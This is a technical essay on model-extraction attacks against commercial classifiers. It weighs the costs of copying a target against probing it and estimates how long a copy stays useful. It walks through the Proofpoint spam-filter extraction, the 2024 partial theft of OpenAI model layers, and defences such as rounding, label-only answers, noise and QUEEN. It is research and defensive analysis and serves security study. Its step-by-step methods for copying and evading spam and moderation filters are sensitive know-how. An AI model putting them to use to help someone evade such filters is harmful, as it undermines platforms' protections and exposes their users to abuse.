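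A provider's private policy raises a similar difficulty. An outsider can pay people or models to apply a guess at the rules, but small differences in the rules change many labels. Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 two questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed those groups negatively. The model flagged 21.8% of comments, close to the human rate. When they combined these into a single question, it flagged 30.2%, so the wording alone changed the label of at least one comment in 12. Someone who wants a classifier to follow a particular platform's policy can learn a good deal from the platform's own decisions.

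Even platforms struggle to automate labelling. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a model that looks up past decisions on similar videos before it labels a new one. Run locally, the model costs 6.8% as much per video as a human annotator. But it reduced human labour by only 27% for one kind of content issue, compared with 52% and 85% for two others. An outsider with no archive of past decisions would presumably do worse, unless they could build one from the target classifier's answers.

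The labelling comparison is also of little use for judging attacks meant to copy the target's mistakes, because Shafran and colleagues measured accuracy and deliberately left fidelity out. A spammer needs to know which messages the filter misclassifies, and no labelling service sells that information. Querying the target reveals its errors, but a copy reproduces only some of them, between 21% and 51% in three attacks by Oliynyk and colleagues with 45,000 labels each. A classifier trained on true labels would make some of the same errors, because different classifiers often misclassify the same pictures. The target's answers are therefore valuable to a spammer only for the additional errors that the copy reproduces.

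## How long does a copy stay useful?

Operators retrain their classifiers, add rules and sometimes shut a service down, so the attacker has limited time to recover the cost of the copy. The calculations so far do not account for these changes.

### Adding time to the break-even count

Suppose it takes t days to collect the answers and train the copy, and the target changes L days after the attacker starts. That leaves L − t days in which to use the copy, and none if t is greater than L. An attacker who wants r useful inputs a day gets r(L − t) of them, so copying is cheaper than probing if

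r(L − t) > n*

In the moderation example, n* was 220 images. If the attacker takes four days to build the copy and then wants 20 images a day, they break even after another 11 days, so the target has to stay the same for more than 15 days. At one image a day, that rises to more than 224 days.

Some attacks need 20 million answers, which would take five and a half years to collect under a rate limit of 10,000 queries a day. These attacks are useful only if the target stays in use for longer than that.

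An attacker in a hurry can use fewer queries and settle for a worse copy. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and Pang (2023) copied commercial classifiers that read emotions from photographs of faces. With about 12,000 queries, their copy of Microsoft's classifier agreed with it on 84% of test pictures. With 1,024 queries, about a twelfth as many, the copy still agreed on 77%.

How long a copy stays useful also depends on when the attacker starts. If the operator replaces the target every 30 days, an attacker who starts at a random point in that cycle gets 11 days of use on average, counting as zero the cases where the target changes before the copy is ready. At 20 images a day, that is about 225 images, barely above the break-even count. An attacker who waits for a replacement and starts at once gets 26 days, or 520 images. Attackers can usually detect a replacement by sending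 the same few hundred inputs every day and checking whether the answers change.

### Gradual change

Many targets change little by little, and the copy's transfer rate falls with them. Let h be the copy's half-life, the number of days in which its transfer rate halves. After x days, a copy that started at s₀ has a transfer rate of

s = s₀ × 2^(−x/h)

If every new candidate has the same chance of working, the attacker can ignore the decline in the copy's success rate for a long time. Starting from 0.3, the rate takes about nine half-lives to fall below one in 1,750, the point at which probing becomes cheaper.

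The half-life matters much more if later candidates for a photograph never work once the first has failed. The copy then saves c(sq − 1) per image, which is 79 cents at the start, and the saving shrinks almost in proportion to the transfer rate. Over its whole life, the copy saves about as much as if it had worked at the original rate for 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, half-lives and then stopped. At 20 images a day, it saves $15.72 a day at first. Recovering the $575 would take 37 days at that rate, so the half-life must be at least about 26 days.

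The attacker can also refresh the copy by sending some new inputs and continuing the training. If a refresh takes 5,000 queries and an hour's work at $50, it costs $57.50, a tenth of the price of starting again. Assume that refreshing and starting again both bring the transfer rate back to 0.3. The best interval balances the money spent on refreshing or replacing the copy against its decline in between. The table shows the attacker's average saving at that interval compared with probing, after paying for the refreshes or new copies but not for the original one.

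| Half-life | Best interval between refreshes | Saving per day | Best interval between new copies | Saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 18 days | $8.49 | Never worthwhile | None |
| 60 days | 28 days | $11.37 | 125 days | $3.70 |
| 180 days | 46 days | $13.15 | 170 days | $8.14 |

A copy with a half-life of 20 days doesn't repay its cost without refreshes, but does so in about two months if the attacker keeps refreshing it. With a half-life of 60 days, refreshing a copy is better than starting again even if it brings the transfer rate back only to about 0.12.

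Starting again makes more sense after an update so large that training on the old answers would make the copy less accurate. The attacker can check by resending 1,000 of the old inputs, which costs $1.50. If 40 answers have changed, the target now answers roughly 3% to 5% of such inputs differently, and a refresh will probably be enough.

Even constant refreshing can't make a copy follow a moving target exactly. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, study a learner that receives random examples while the classifier that labels them keeps changing. Let Δ be the share of inputs whose label changes between one example and the next, and let d measure the complexity of the boundary (for a straight one, roughly the number of features). If the learner uses only the latest m answers, having too few of them causes an error of about d/m. Using more brings in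 older answers, and since the average one is m/2 queries old, about mΔ/2 of them are out of date. The total error is lowest when

m = √(2d/Δ)

and it then equals √(2dΔ). The bounds that Hanneke and colleagues give have this form, apart from constants and a logarithm.

For a filter with 100 features that changes its answer on 1% of inputs every day, an attacker who collects 10,000 answers a day should train on roughly the last day and a half of answers, and can expect an error of about 1.4%. The error grows with the square root of the filter's rate of change, so making the filter change four times as fast only doubles the error. To halve the error, the attacker needs four times as many answers a day.

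### The Proofpoint case

In 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers copied part of the spam filter of Proofpoint, a company that screens email for other organisations. They published their code and the scored emails they had collected in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019).

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the steps. The researchers discovered that Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores into email headers, technical lines that most readers never see. They sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores. Each email had several, so they chose the one that correlated best with the rest, "mlxlogscore", which generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher scores for safer messages. They then trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in a message, regardless of their order. They searched this copy of the filter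 to find which words raised the score and which lowered it ("unsub" lowered it). Finally, they used these findings to write malicious emails that got good scores from the real filter.

The attackers didn't have to pay for the classifier's scores or have a mailbox behind the filter. If they sent a message to an address that didn't exist, the customer's mail server could return it with the scores still in the header.

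NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, lists the problem as affecting Proofpoint Email Protection up to 8 September 2019. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint rated the severity 3.7 out of 10, or "low". It argued that it updates its spam rules every five minutes, that most customers also use a second engine that adapts in real time to each recipient, and that mlxlogscore is only an interim score.

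A copy may outlast Proofpoint's five-minute updates, because an operator can update a filter that often without moving most of its boundary. Suppose the operator of the two-feature spam filter adds a rule every five minutes that blocks one newly reported web address. After a year the filter has more than 105,000 new rules, but for messages without those addresses the boundary is still L + E/2 = 4, and the advertiser's copy works as well as before. If each update instead made the copy useless, an attacker sending 10,000 queries a day would collect only about 35 answers before having to start over. How long a copy lasts depends on how many of the attacker's messages get a different answer after an update, but Proofpoint gave only the frequency of its updates. The researchers' emails scored well on the live filter, so if Proofpoint was already updating its rules this often in 2019, the updates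 didn't stop the attack. Rules that block individual messages can make copying more attractive, because the spammer then needs a steady supply of new messages.

The engine that adapts to each recipient is a better defence. An attacker who sends test messages to one address learns how the engine treats mail to that address. If the boundaries for different recipients had nothing in common, the attacker would need a separate copy for each person, and few spammers send one person enough different messages to reach the break-even count. But the boundaries presumably have a lot in common, because a filter has to work for a new recipient before it has seen any of that person's mail, and a copy could still learn the common part. Proofpoint says its engine is not susceptible to this attack but gives no test results, and the engine can only help customers who use it.

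Proofpoint's point about the interim score is the weakest of the three. The company says it doesn't use mlxlogscore directly to block spam. But a spammer can use any score that tends to rise and fall with the final one, and the researchers picked mlxlogscore because it was related to the filter's other scores, including those for spam and phishing. They couldn't learn the filter's threshold from the copy, so they would have had to test messages on the real filter to find it, or else raise the score well beyond what seemed necessary.

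As its main fix, Proofpoint told customers to turn on Recipient Verification, which stops messages to non-existent addresses before they reach the customer's mail server, so that no scores go back to the sender. Someone with a real mailbox behind the filter could still read the scores. Customers could prevent that too by removing the header that contains them, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective.

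Neither change affects a copy that already exists, but both make it hard to refresh. Without refreshes, a copy with a half-life of 60 days has the equivalent of about 87 days of full-strength use left. Making refreshes hard is a more dependable way to end a copy's usefulness than updating rules frequently, provided customers change their settings.

### How much do commercial classifiers change?

For *HAPI* (2022), Chen, Jin and colleagues sent the same inputs to services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others at intervals between 2020 and 2022. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and data set. Liang and colleagues later used these records to study how model extraction had changed over the same years. The table shows how often a service gave the same label about a year later. The last row is from Chen and colleagues, and the others are from Liang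 and colleagues.

| Service and inputs | Years | Same label |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, faces (RAFDB collection) | 2020–2021 | 99.76% |
| Microsoft, faces (EXPW collection) | 2020–2021 | 99.44% |
| Microsoft, faces (FER+ collection) | 2020–2021 | 96.07% |
| Google, faces (EXPW collection) | 2020–2021 | 90.83% |
| Amazon, film reviews | 2020–2021 | 83.20% |
| Amazon, film reviews | 2021–2022 | 99.41% |
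| IBM, spoken digits | 2020–2021 | 79.4% |

Most of the face classifiers hardly changed in a year. Amazon's review classifier changed a lot between 2020 and 2021 but very little between 2021 and 2022, so how long a copy stayed useful depended on when the attacker made it. A copy that agreed with the classifier on 85% of reviews in 2020 could have agreed on as few as 68% a year later, while a copy made in 2021 would have lost at most 0.6 percentage points of agreement by 2022.

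The answers changed much more than the accuracy did. IBM's service gave a different answer for 20.6% of the spoken digits, yet its accuracy rose by only 4%, probably because the update introduced new errors while correcting old ones. An attacker who depended on particular errors might find many of them gone.

The figures describe ordinary inputs, so they may overstate how long a copy stays useful for evasion. If the attacker has altered inputs only just enough to cross the classifier's boundary, a slight shift of that boundary can make all of them fail while changing few answers to ordinary inputs. Altering inputs enough to put them some way past the boundary helps here too.

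An update can also make a target easier to copy. After Microsoft updated its classifier, the classifier's accuracy on the FER+ pictures rose by three points, and new copies agreed with it about six points more often than copies of the old version had. Liang and colleagues put this down to a better model and saw no clear sign that any of the services had strengthened their defences.

Unannounced updates cause trouble for honest customers. Chen and colleagues describe a business that accepts a speech classifier's answer when its confidence is above 90% and otherwise asks a person. If an update lowers the confidence by 10% without changing the answers, its staff have far more work. In Microsoft's speech service, average confidence on the spoken digits instead rose by 31.7% between 2020 and 2021, while accuracy fell by 1.5%. A business with a fixed threshold would have accepted more answers from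 a slightly worse classifier.

Sometimes the service disappears altogether. Microsoft withdrew its emotion classifier because people could misuse it to stereotype or discriminate against others. A copy made to evade that classifier became useless, since there was nothing left to evade, but one used to classify emotions became more valuable because nobody could buy the original any more. Because people could still use such a copy, the withdrawal couldn't fully prevent the misuse.

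### Targets that change on purpose

Several research groups have proposed deliberately changing the target classifier so that copies go out of date. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) describes one such system, which derives a pool of variants from one trained classifier and retrains each on different data. The system answers each query with whichever variant is most confident, and after a while it replaces the whole pool with a new one.

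Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested four defences of this type, including an earlier version of Morphence. They trained copies on the defended classifiers' answers, used the copies to disguise malware, and measured what share of the disguised malware also fooled the target. That share averaged 56% and 50.3% on two collections of Android apps. On a collection of Windows programs it averaged 12.9%, partly because the attacker could add features to a program but not remove any. Their best method, which kept only disguises that fooled at least three of four different copies, reached 96% on the Android apps and 42% on the Windows programs.

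The defences did badly partly because two of them hardly changed. One produced new variants only when the system was idle, and the other calculated that its best strategy was to use the same variant every time. Morphence did change, but on a schedule that an attacker could discover. Rashid and Such sent it one input thousands of times, watched for changes in the answer and concluded that it replaced its pool after 1,000 queries or fewer. Here the lifetime is measured in queries rather than days, and an attacker who knows it can finish collecting answers before the next change, since a few hundred were often enough to make a good enough copy. Rashid and Such therefore recommend that a defence should not time its changes by user activity alone.

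The most successful of the four, StratDef, combined very different types of classifier and chose among them at random. On one of the Android collections, fewer than 1% of the disguises transferred to it. But probing still worked on that collection, and against most of the defences it took fewer than about 100 queries on average. If one disguise in 100 transfers and probing takes 100 queries, a copy saves no queries. A defence like StratDef can therefore make copying pointless and still leave the classifier easy to evade by probing.

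This also gives honest users inconsistent answers. When given the same input repeatedly, StratDef varied its answers by an average of 5.7% on one Android collection and 2.7% on the Windows programs. A customer's computer could block a software company's program that it accepted a minute earlier, and the company couldn't reliably reproduce the problem. Morphence was more consistent between changes but raised more false alarms than most of the other defences.

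Replacing the target with a newly trained version doesn't necessarily help, because inputs that fool one version often fool the next. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for classifiers that someone has stolen by breaking into a server. Its system, Neo, trains each new version with some extra artificial data, which shifts its boundary slightly. An input designed to fool the stolen version then fits that version better than the new one by an unusual margin, and Neo filters it out. Neo withstood seven to ten successive thefts, while earlier methods, adapted to the same purpose, withstood fewer than one on average. The operator must have the exact model that the attacker used, so Neo might well do worse against a copy trained on the classifier's answers, whose boundary the operator can't see.

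A simpler defence is to keep one classifier and flip some of its labels at random, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that doing this at a constant rate doesn't prevent extraction. If the target flips 10% of its labels independently, an attacker who sends each query five times and takes the majority answer is wrong less than 1% of the time. Honest users, who ask once, get a wrong answer 10% of the time. In the moderation example, repeating each query five times raises the cost of the copy from $575 to $875. But a prober also has to repeat every query, so the break-even count falls from 220 to about 67, as it would if the operator raised the price fivefold.

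*MISLEADER* (2025) avoids inconsistent answers by averaging the scores of several models instead of switching between them. Each model is trained to imitate the original classifier on ordinary inputs and to make a copy disagree with it as much as possible on altered ones. The same input always gets the same answer until the operator changes the models, so the defence doesn't shorten a copy's lifetime and has to work by making the copy worse from the start.

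## How much do rounding, withholding and distorting scores help?

An operator can make a classifier harder to copy by putting less information into each answer. The mildest way is to round the scores. Suppose the operator of the two-feature spam filter starts reporting only two decimals. The three harmless messages the advertiser used to copy the filter then score 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03 instead of 0.0180, 0.0474 and 0.0293. The advertiser undoes the curve as before, gets −3.89, −2.94 and −3.48, and concludes that the constant is −3.89, a link adds 0.95 and an exclamation mark adds 0.42. The true values are −4, 1 and 0.5.

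The copy is still good enough for the advertiser. It classifies only two messages differently from the filter, one with nine exclamation marks and no links, and one with seven exclamation marks and one link. It correctly predicts that the advertiser's own message, which has four exclamation marks, will pass with two links but not with three.

### How much error rounding leaves

Rounding a score p to k decimals changes it by at most 0.5 × 10^−k. The attacker is trying to find ln(p/(1 − p)), and a small change in p changes that quantity by the same amount divided by p(1 − p). The error is therefore at most about

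0.5 × 10^−k / (p(1 − p))

Rounding a score p to two decimals can shift its log-odds by up to about 0.02 when p is 0.5, 0.28 when p is 0.018 (the empty message's score), and 0.5 when p is 0.99. These estimates are less accurate for extreme scores. A reported 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which puts the log-odds between 4.18 and 5.29, and a reported 1.00 gives only a lower limit.

Rounding therefore hides the most about inputs on which the classifier is confident, including the innocent messages that a spammer would prefer to send. Rounded to one decimal place, the scores for all three of the advertiser's messages are 0.0 and reveal almost nothing. To learn more, the advertiser would have to send messages closer to the boundary, where a misjudged message gets flagged.

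An attacker can reduce the effect of rounding by sending more queries. Each must be a different message, because repeating a message returns the same rounded score. Some scores are rounded up and others down, so the errors partly cancel when the attacker fits one set of weights to all the answers. If the errors behave as if random, a hundred times as many answers reduce the error in the fitted weights to about a tenth.

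A score with two decimals has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits of information, while a label from a two-class filter carries at most one. The scores Amazon returned in 2016 had 16 significant digits, or up to 53 bits. Rounding them to two decimals discards most of that information, but each score can still carry as much as several labels.

Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on logistic models with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference to their attack, and BigML already reported only five. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from the same number of queries that returned only labels.

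Rounding protected decision trees better, because the attack on a tree uses the score to tell one leaf from another. Leaves that score 0.9312 and 0.9308 look different with four decimals and identical with three. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees the team tried. On two others, one for tax data and one that sorts email by importance, rounding had no effect until the scores had only two decimals. The tax tree has 51 classes, so the label alone probably separates many of its leaves. Rounding the confidence score doesn't protect trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the prediction itself identifies the leaf.

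The operator of a tree can also refuse inputs with blank features. In the team's simulations on eight trees, copying seven of them then took 1.5 to 4.3 times as many queries. Some copies were also worse. The copy of a spam-detection tree agreed with its target on 87.2% of test inputs, down from 99.7%.

### Returning only labels

The next step is to withhold scores altogether. The table compares the number of queries needed to copy a model with and without scores. The first three rows are averages from Tramèr and colleagues, and the last is for a single tree, trained on census data, that Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied. The costs assume a price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries.

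| Target | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only | Cost with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 2,050 | $3.08 |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 | $39 |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 | 108,200 | $162 |
| Decision tree | 18,323 | 244,188 | $366 |

When a service returns labels without scores, an attacker needs about 50 times as many queries to copy a two-class logistic model, and about 100 times as many to copy one with several classes. The factor of 50 is close to what we would expect, since one of Amazon's scores holds as much information as 53 one-bit labels. An attacker who accepts a slightly worse copy needs fewer queries. Tramèr and colleagues used 827 labels on average to copy the two-class models, and their copies agreed with the originals on more than 99% of test inputs.

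The multipliers for the neural network and the tree are smaller, but the copies were also worse. The network's copies agreed with their targets on 99.2% of test inputs, compared with over 99.9% when the attacker had scores. For the tree, Chandrasekaran and colleagues report only accuracy, which was 80.2% for the copy and 81.2% for the target. Withholding scores doesn't always help. For a tree trained on the steak survey, their label-only method took 1,334 queries, about a quarter as many as the method that used scores.

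An attack that takes only 41 or 260 queries stays cheap even if that number rises a hundredfold. The filter would flag roughly half of the 2,050 queries, which may bother a spammer more than the fee.

The same multipliers would matter much more in the moderation example. If the copy took 2.5 million queries instead of 50,000, it would cost $4,250 instead of $575, and the break-even count would rise from 220 to about 1,620. A hundredfold increase in queries would raise the break-even count to about 3,050. Probing would cost the same, because the figure of 1,750 queries comes from methods that use only labels. An attacker who wanted 1,000 images would switch to probing and pay $2,625 instead of $580.

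### Why neural networks lose less

That calculation probably exaggerates the benefit for image classifiers. Copying a logistic model by solving equations uses every digit of a score, but training a neural network on the target's answers produces only an approximation, and most of its errors come from training on too few pictures. The later digits of a score hardly reduce those errors. When the target is almost certain about a picture, the full list of scores adds little information beyond the label.

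*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference on four image classifiers. The attacker knew the target's architecture and sent it 50,000 photographs from another collection. The table gives the accuracy of the best copy from several attacks.

| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Copy, full scores | Copy, one decimal | Copy, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 everyday categories (CIFAR-10) | 93.7% | 87.9% | 87.4% | 86.2% |
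| 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 75.1% | 66.0% | 64.8% | 61.2% |
| 256 kinds of object (Caltech256) | 85.7% | 83.0% | 81.8% | 75.8% |
| 200 species of bird (CUB200) | 82.2% | 71.3% | 66.3% | 53.3% |

Withholding scores lowered the copy's accuracy by less than two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 18 on the birds. The label for a photograph of a gull names one species, while the scores also show which other species scored almost as high. This information is useful when there are many similar classes. A moderation filter that only passes or blocks pictures has two classes, so its operator should probably expect a result closer to the first row than to the last.

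The label-only copies did so well partly because an attacker can turn labels back into rough scores. One attack sends several slightly shifted or rotated versions of the same picture and averages the answers. If seven of ten versions come back as "frog" and three as "cat", the target's score for "frog" is presumably lower than if all ten had come back as "frog". This raised the accuracy of the label-only copy from 83.5% to 86.2% on CIFAR-10 and added four points on the birds. Each picture takes several queries, so withholding the scores still makes the attack somewhat more expensive.

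Other experiments allow a rough estimate of the multiplier for an attacker who doesn't use this trick. The simplest CIFAR-10 attack lost 3.8 points when it had only labels. In Oliynyk and colleagues' tests with similar photographs, making up a gap of that size took two to three times as many labels. In the moderation example, tripling the queries would raise the break-even count only from 220 to about 280. Even that may be too high, because many published attacks that use 50,000 queries or fewer already rely on labels alone.

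Withholding scores also hurts honest customers. The business mentioned earlier, which accepts a classifier's answer when its confidence is above 90% and otherwise asks a person, can't do this if it receives only labels. Scores rounded to two decimals would be enough. An operator whose customers use scores in this way might reasonably decide that lowering the accuracy of a thief's copy by a few points isn't worth inconveniencing them.

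### Recovering the weights from labels

Withholding scores doesn't fully protect a network's weights either. To compute the weights, an attacker finds the creases in the network's function, where a unit switches on or off. Without scores the attacker can't see these creases directly, but can still use labels to trace the decision boundary, which bends where it crosses a crease.

Suppose the attacker finds that the boundaries between classes bend at a = 1, b = 2 and at a = 2, b = 4 in the earlier example, where the unit is max(0, 2a − b). If this unit caused both bends, its crease passes through both points and must be the line 2a − b = 0. The weights are therefore in the ratio 2 to −1, the same ratio found from the scores. In a larger network, the attacker also has to work out which bends belong to the same unit.

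Liu and colleagues, whose attack on small convolutional networks works from either scores or labels, date the first label-only methods to 2024. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented one that they described as polynomial, meaning that the work it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo challenged this at CRYPTO in August 2026, in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* They argue that the attack's assumptions become harder to satisfy in deeper layers, and that the number of queries needed to satisfy them can grow exponentially with depth. That would make the attack impractical on ordinary networks. If each extra layer doubled the number of queries, the 34th layer would take 8.6 billion times as many as the first. Ito and colleagues also propose a way around part of the problem, so their paper doesn't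 show that withholding scores makes deep networks safe.

Rounding may be a serious obstacle to the attacks that do use scores. To measure a crease at a point x, the attacker takes a small step δ in each direction and computes

F(x + δ) + F(x − δ) − 2F(x)

where F is the network's output. If the operator rounds F to k decimals, the rounding errors in this sum can add up to 2 × 10^−k. In the example, a step of 0.1 gave totals of 0.2 for a and 0.1 for b. With two decimals, each total could be wrong by 0.02, so the attacker would know only that the ratio lies between 1.5 and 2.75. With a step of 0.001 the totals are 0.002 and 0.001, and the rounding hides both. A larger step would help, but in a big network it would cross the creases of other units and mix their effects together. Some error remains even without deliberate rounding, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits.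 Xu, Zhang and Wang devote a 2026 paper, *Finite-Precision Error Analysis of Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, to this problem.

### The 2024 attack on language models

The best-known case of companies changing an interface because of an extraction attack involves language models rather than classifiers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with less than $20 of queries.

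A language model chooses the next token (a word or fragment of a word) by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. It computes these scores by multiplying a list of h internal numbers by a large table of weights with one row for each token. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same h lists. The attacker collects lists until each new one is a mixture of those already collected. The number collected before that point is h, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The same lists reveal the table of weights, except for an arbitrary choice of internal coordinates. The team also found h for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its full table would cost under $2,000.

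OpenAI's interface returned scores for only the few most likely fragments, which should have prevented this. But it let customers add a bonus to any fragment's score, a feature meant for encouraging or banning particular words. The attacker could give each fragment in turn a bonus large enough to push it into the top few, read its score and subtract the bonus.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack. The paper recommended, among other measures, refusing requests that both use the bonus and ask for scores. This makes the attack about ten times more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker who sees only the chosen fragment can raise the bonus until the choice changes, which reveals the difference between two scores. An operator who withholds scores therefore also has to check whether customers can reconstruct them from other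 features.

The attack recovered only one layer, which is not enough to run the model. It has limited direct relevance to copying a classifier, but it shows that an attacker can use precise scores to recover part of a very large network at low cost.

### Random noise

Operators can also make some answers wrong. As mentioned earlier, flipping labels at random doesn't work well, because the attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an attack takes q queries without noise, and noise makes each label wrong with probability at most ρ, where ρ is below one half, then the attack needs at most

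(8 / (1 − 2ρ)²) × q × ln(q/δ)

queries with noise, where δ is a small allowance for failure.

For a given rate of noise, the defence adds only a logarithmic factor, because the chance of a wrong majority vote falls exponentially as the attacker adds repetitions. A longer attack has more votes, all of which must be right, but a few more repetitions per vote are enough to make up for that.

The digit classifier had taken 900 labels to copy. With 40% of labels flipped and δ = 0.05, the formula allows for about 1.8 million queries, but the team needed only 36,546 using a method designed for noisy answers. At Amazon's old price, the bill rose from $0.09 to $3.65. Honest customers would have received wrong answers 40% of the time, too often for the service to be worth paying for.

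Noise helps more when it depends on the input. A defence by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues uses a slightly different straight boundary for every query. These boundaries give the same answer for inputs far from them, so most customers notice little. Near the boundaries, the answer is almost random, and repeating the query doesn't settle it. Efficient attacks send most of their queries there, and all those that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried against this defence failed.

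A cruder attack still worked. It sends random inputs from across the space, adds up those with one label and subtracts those with the other. The random errors largely cancel, and the total points in roughly the same direction as the target's weights. Reaching an ε of 0.1, a difference of about six degrees between the two boundaries, took at most 10,000 queries, or $15 at $1.50 per 1,000. Reaching an ε of 0.001 took about ten million queries, or $15,000.

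Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that there is "no free lunch" for the defender, but the defence did make precise copying take more than 10,000 times as many queries. Without it, an even more precise copy took 900. The defence does little against an attacker who accepts a copy that disagrees with the target on 3% of evenly spread inputs. Customers whose inputs lie near the boundary will also find that the answer changes from one query to the next.

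Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, limits what anyone can learn about an individual training example. It isn't meant to keep the classifier itself secret. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero, which produces a classifier that reveals nothing about the data but that anyone can copy.

### Distortion aimed at the copy

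Independent errors average out over many queries, but errors that follow a pattern may not. If the operator of the toy filter adds 0.1 to the sum for every link before computing the reported score, every copy will learn that a link adds 1.1, however many queries the attacker makes. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) develop this idea mathematically in *Model Privacy* and conclude that an effective defence should tailor its distortions to the queries and to the way the attacker learns. They also propose comparing only defences that harm honest users equally, because an operator can defeat any thief by returning pure noise.

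Several defences tailor their distortions to how neural networks learn. A network learns from each answer by adjusting its weights slightly to bring its own scores closer to that answer. Prediction poisoning, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed in 2020, distorts the scores so that the copy adjusts its weights in as wrong a direction as possible. The operator limits how far the returned scores may differ from the true ones.

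*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) goes further and tries to reverse the copy's training. Suppose the target scores a picture 0.8 for "frog" and 0.2 for "cat", while the copy currently gives 0.6 and 0.4. Returning the true scores would train the copy to raise "frog" by 0.2. QUEEN doubles the copy's scores and subtracts the true ones, which gives 0.4 for "frog" and 0.6 for "cat". A copy trained on those scores lowers "frog" by 0.2. The operator can't see the copy, so it trains several small networks and uses their average to estimate the copy's scores. QUEEN starts doing this for a class once a series of queries has covered enough of the region where that class's most typical examples lie.

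These methods are very effective against an attacker who trusts the scores, but much less effective against one who doesn't. The table shows Chen and colleagues' results for a CIFAR-10 classifier and an attacker with 50,000 photographs.

| Defence | Copy trained on the returned scores | Best copy from any attack | Target's accuracy for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 87.4% | 92.7% |
| Random noise in the scores | 66.2% | 86.4% | 92.7% |
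| Prediction poisoning | 84.6% | 87.2% | 92.7% |
| ModelGuard-W | 74.9% | 85.2% | 92.7% |
| Labels only | 83.8% | 85.2% | 92.7% |
| QUEEN | 10.0% | 84.2% | 90.0% |

With ten classes, a copy that guessed would have 10% accuracy. But an attacker who discards QUEEN's scores and keeps only the labels gets a copy with 81.2% accuracy. The most successful attack on QUEEN, from the ModelGuard paper, tries to undo the distortion. The attacker applies the same distortion to many possible lists of scores, finds the ones that would have produced the answer received, and averages them.

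This attack defeated prediction poisoning almost completely. On the Caltech256 classifier, Tang and colleagues found that poisoning lowered the accuracy of an ordinary copy from 83.0% to 66.2%, and that undoing the distortion brought it back to 82.8%. The result probably overstates the attack's success somewhat, because they assumed that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works and, to save computing, considered only lists of scores close to the true scores, which a real attacker wouldn't know.

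Tang and colleagues' own stronger defence, ModelGuard-S, can't be undone in this way because it destroys information. For each label, the operator keeps an ordered collection of past answers. If any of them are close enough to a new answer, the customer receives the first that is. Otherwise, the new answer joins the collection. Many different lists of scores are therefore replaced by the same one, and the attacker can't tell which was the original. The operator returns the first match so that the same input always gets the same answer. When Tang and colleagues returned the closest match instead, up to 2,443 of 50,000 answers changed on a second pass, and the attacker could use the changes to estimate the original scores more closely.

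ModelGuard-S protects a classifier about as well as withholding scores and returning only labels. The best copy of the bird classifier was right 55.6% of the time under ModelGuard-S and 53.3% with labels only. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 85.4% and 86.2%.

The advantage of ModelGuard-S is that customers still get an approximate score, and the label never changes. Tang and colleagues tested whether customers could use these scores to tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. With moderate distortion, a familiar picture still scored higher than an unfamiliar one more than 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. Labels alone give 50%, because every label comes with the same apparent confidence. ModelGuard-S is therefore a reasonable compromise for an operator whose customers need to know when the classifier is unsure, provided the task has enough classes for the defence to make a difference.

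QUEEN is harder to justify on these figures. It reduced the best CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points and the service's own accuracy by 2.7, so customers received about 38% more wrong answers. Returning only labels reduced the best copy's accuracy by 2.2 points without changing any of the labels.

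## How much do rate limits, prices and identity checks help?

An operator can also leave the answers unchanged but make them slower or more expensive to collect. Honest customers still get correct scores, but they may have to wait, pay more or prove who they are.

### Rate limits and deadlines

A rate limit caps the number of queries an account may send in a given period. At one query a second, the 50,000 queries needed for the copy in the moderation example take 13.9 hours, and an attack that needs 20 million takes 231 days. Neither delay matters much to an attacker who is in no hurry. Someone who wanted a free substitute for Microsoft's face classifier in 2020 could have waited 231 days, because the classifier changed fewer than 4% of its answers in a year.

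A rate limit matters when the target changes before the attacker has finished. Suppose the operator replaces the moderation classifier every day, and nothing the attacker learned about the old version works on the new one. An attacker with one account can send 86,400 queries to each version. Probing takes 1,750 queries per useful image, so it yields about 49 images a day. If training the copy takes little time, it is ready with ten hours left, enough for 36,400 queries to test candidates. If each candidate has a 0.3 chance of transferring, those queries yield about 10,900 useful images.

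If the operator replaces the classifier every 12 hours, the attacker can send only 43,200 queries to each version. That is too few to finish the copy, but probing still yields about 49 images a day. Under the same rate limit, whether copying or probing works better therefore depends on how often the operator replaces the classifier.

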